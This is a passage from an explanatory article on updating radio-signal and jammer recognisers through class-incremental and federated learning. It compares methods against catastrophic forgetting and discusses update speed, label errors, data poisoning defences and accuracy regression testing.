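A new type may also require new features, and learning them changes the network's weights. If training uses only the new type, every example raises that type's score and lowers the others, with no old examples to counteract this. The network can then lose the ability to recognise old types, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Class-incremental learning is designed to add classes in stages without this loss.

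Raichur and colleagues compared several safeguards in their five-step test on the highway data. Each step after the first adds two interference classes.

| Method | Main safeguard | Accuracy after step 2 | Accuracy after step 5 | Final F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning | None | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.033 |
| EWC | Slows changes to weights that matter for old classes | 0.49% | 0.04% | 0.071 |
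| LwF | Trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs | 52.39% | 2.52% | 0.026 |
| Replay | Mixes stored examples into the training data | 95.97% | 95.75% | 0.594 |
| iCaRL | Combines stored examples with earlier outputs | 95.43% | 95.14% | 0.601 |
| Raichur and colleagues | Combines stored examples with a contrastive loss | 96.16% | 96.18% | 0.601 |

Stored examples made by far the biggest difference. The methods that only protected weights or imitated earlier outputs failed almost completely by the last step. Raichur and colleagues' own method was about one percentage point more accurate than iCaRL, but the two methods' F1 scores were equal.

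Their method is called Bayesian because the network learns how much weight to give each of its two losses. It minimises

$$L=\frac{L_{\text{CE}}}{2\sigma_1^2}+\frac{L_{\text{CL}}}{2\sigma_2^2}+\log\sigma_1+\log\sigma_2$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, $L_{\text{CL}}$ is the contrastive loss, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ represent the uncertainty of each. For fixed losses, the best $\sigma^2$ equals the loss itself, so a loss of 4 gets a weight of 1/8 and a loss of 0.25 gets a weight of 2. The logarithms prevent the network from lowering the total by making both uncertainties enormous. This saves developers from choosing the balance by hand, but one version with a fixed weight of 0.9 had a slightly higher F1 score, at 0.612.

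The test was easier for the rare classes than it looks, because the store had room for every interference recording in the training set. It could hold 2,000 examples, or about 182 for each of the 11 classes at the end, and no interference class has more than 79 snapshots. The results therefore show that a small store can preserve the background classes, but not whether a rare jammer remains recognisable after the system has discarded most of its recordings. With 200 types, the same store would hold only ten examples of each.

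Developers can avoid this problem by keeping every recording of a rare type, since these recordings take up little space and may be impossible to replace. There are far more background recordings, so developers can discard most of them as long as the rest still cover different sites, receivers and times of day.

### Sharing a new type between stations

A jammer that one roadside station has recorded may soon pass another station. In the system of Gaikwad and colleagues, a central server averages the weights of the stations' networks and sends the result back, so every station can learn about a new jammer without receiving recordings of it.

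To test this, the researchers trained a central network on seven of the first highway's 11 classes. Each of four local networks then learned one of the remaining classes, and the server combined them over ten rounds. Accuracy reached 99.51%, but the F1 score was only 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across five training runs. Ordinary averaging with momentum reached 98.31% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.10. The new method was much better at recognising rare interference, but still unreliable. All four "stations" used data from a single bridge, so the experiment did not include differences between sites.

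A second experiment moved from the first highway to the other, with three new interference classes. The system had an accuracy of 95.81%, a precision of 0.738 and a recall of 0.930, so about a quarter of its positive reports were wrong. The researchers conclude that robust adaptation would require more labelled interference data.

They also found that, in the large indoor hall, networks adapted to three arrangements of reflecting surfaces did much worse in a fourth. Replacing one of the original three with the fourth largely solved the problem. A few recordings from a missing condition can evidently help more than many from conditions the training set already covers.

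### From a flagged signal to an updated recogniser

In service, an update begins when the recogniser flags a signal that fits no known type. The receiver should store the IQ samples, because a spectrogram or a list of pulse measurements may leave out a feature that later proves important. It should also store the time, place and receiver settings. An analyst then groups the recording with similar ones and tries to identify the source. Developers add the labelled recordings to the training set, retrain the recogniser, test it on old and new types, and send it to the receivers.

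The F-35 incident during the 2022 deployment followed a simpler version of this loop. Intelligence about the site had already provided the right label, which is the hardest part of the problem.

The US Air Force aims to complete such updates in three hours, compared with the six-month average that specialists gave in the RAND study. Press reports in February 2026 described a Lockheed Martin test on the F-35, but their claims come from the company that makes the aircraft. A short update time would be an achievement, but it would not show how well the updated system recognises the new signal or whether it still recognises the old ones.

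Computing alone can take more than three hours. Ott and colleagues took 11.4 hours to train the quadruplet network on graphics processors introduced in 2017. Newer hardware would be faster, but a prototypical network could add the new signal type immediately by computing a new average. Developers could release this provisional version first and replace it after a full retraining.

Distributing a model takes little time over a good connection. The 45 megabytes of weights in the network Gaikwad and colleagues used would take six minutes to send at one megabit per second and an hour at a tenth of that speed. Labelling is harder to speed up because the information needed may not exist yet. Analysts can usually group recordings long before they know who sent the signals, so a provisional label such as "unknown type 7" could let other receivers recognise the signal while the investigation continues.

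### Wrong labels, planted data and lost accuracy

Fast updating leaves less time to catch wrong labels, which do the most damage when a type has few examples. Suppose an analyst labels six recordings as a new type, but one belongs to an old type whose features lie 12 units away. The mistake moves the new type's average 2 units towards the old one. With 60 recordings, the same mistake would move it only 0.2 units. Automatic labelling can make the problem worse, because the recogniser is then trained on its own wrong labels.

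An adversary may also transmit signals to corrupt the training data. A system that automatically learns from whatever it receives gives outsiders some control over its next version. Developers can limit this by quarantining new recordings until an analyst has checked them against other evidence, such as the transmitter's location or recordings from a different kind of sensor. They can also cap the influence of any one source and record where each example came from so that they can remove it later.

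Sharing weights creates a similar vulnerability, because one compromised station can affect all the others. Gaikwad and colleagues assume that most stations work properly, and suggest adding fault-tolerant methods where failures or attacks are common. One such method replaces the average of the stations' updates with the median. If three stations leave a weight unchanged and a fourth changes it by 1, the average change is 0.25 and the median is 0. This blocks a malicious update, but it also blocks a legitimate one from the only station that has detected a new jammer. In the highway test, the median method's F1 score was 0.13, slightly better than the 0.10 for averaging with momentum, but none of the stations was malicious.

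Even a correct update can lower a recogniser's overall accuracy. Suppose a new type accounts for 1% of signals, and an update raises its detection rate from zero to 90%. If accuracy on all other signals falls from 98% to 97%, overall accuracy drops from 97.02% to 96.93%. The update may still be worthwhile if the new signal is a missile radar, but not if the added errors are mainly on another missile radar. Developers therefore need to check accuracy on each important type separately before releasing an update.

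Small losses in accuracy are hard to detect. If developers tested two versions on separate sets of signals, they would need about 3,800 independent signals per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both versions on the same signals usually requires fewer, because developers can see which answers changed. A permanent test collection makes this comparison quick, but developers must keep its recordings out of the training set, even when they have only a few of a rare signal type.

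If there is no time for a full test, the receiver can run the old and new versions side by side. It can keep the old version's answers for established types and use the new version only to add a provisional warning about the new type. If the two versions disagreed, the operator would know that the identification is uncertain. Engineers could also withdraw the new version without losing the old one.
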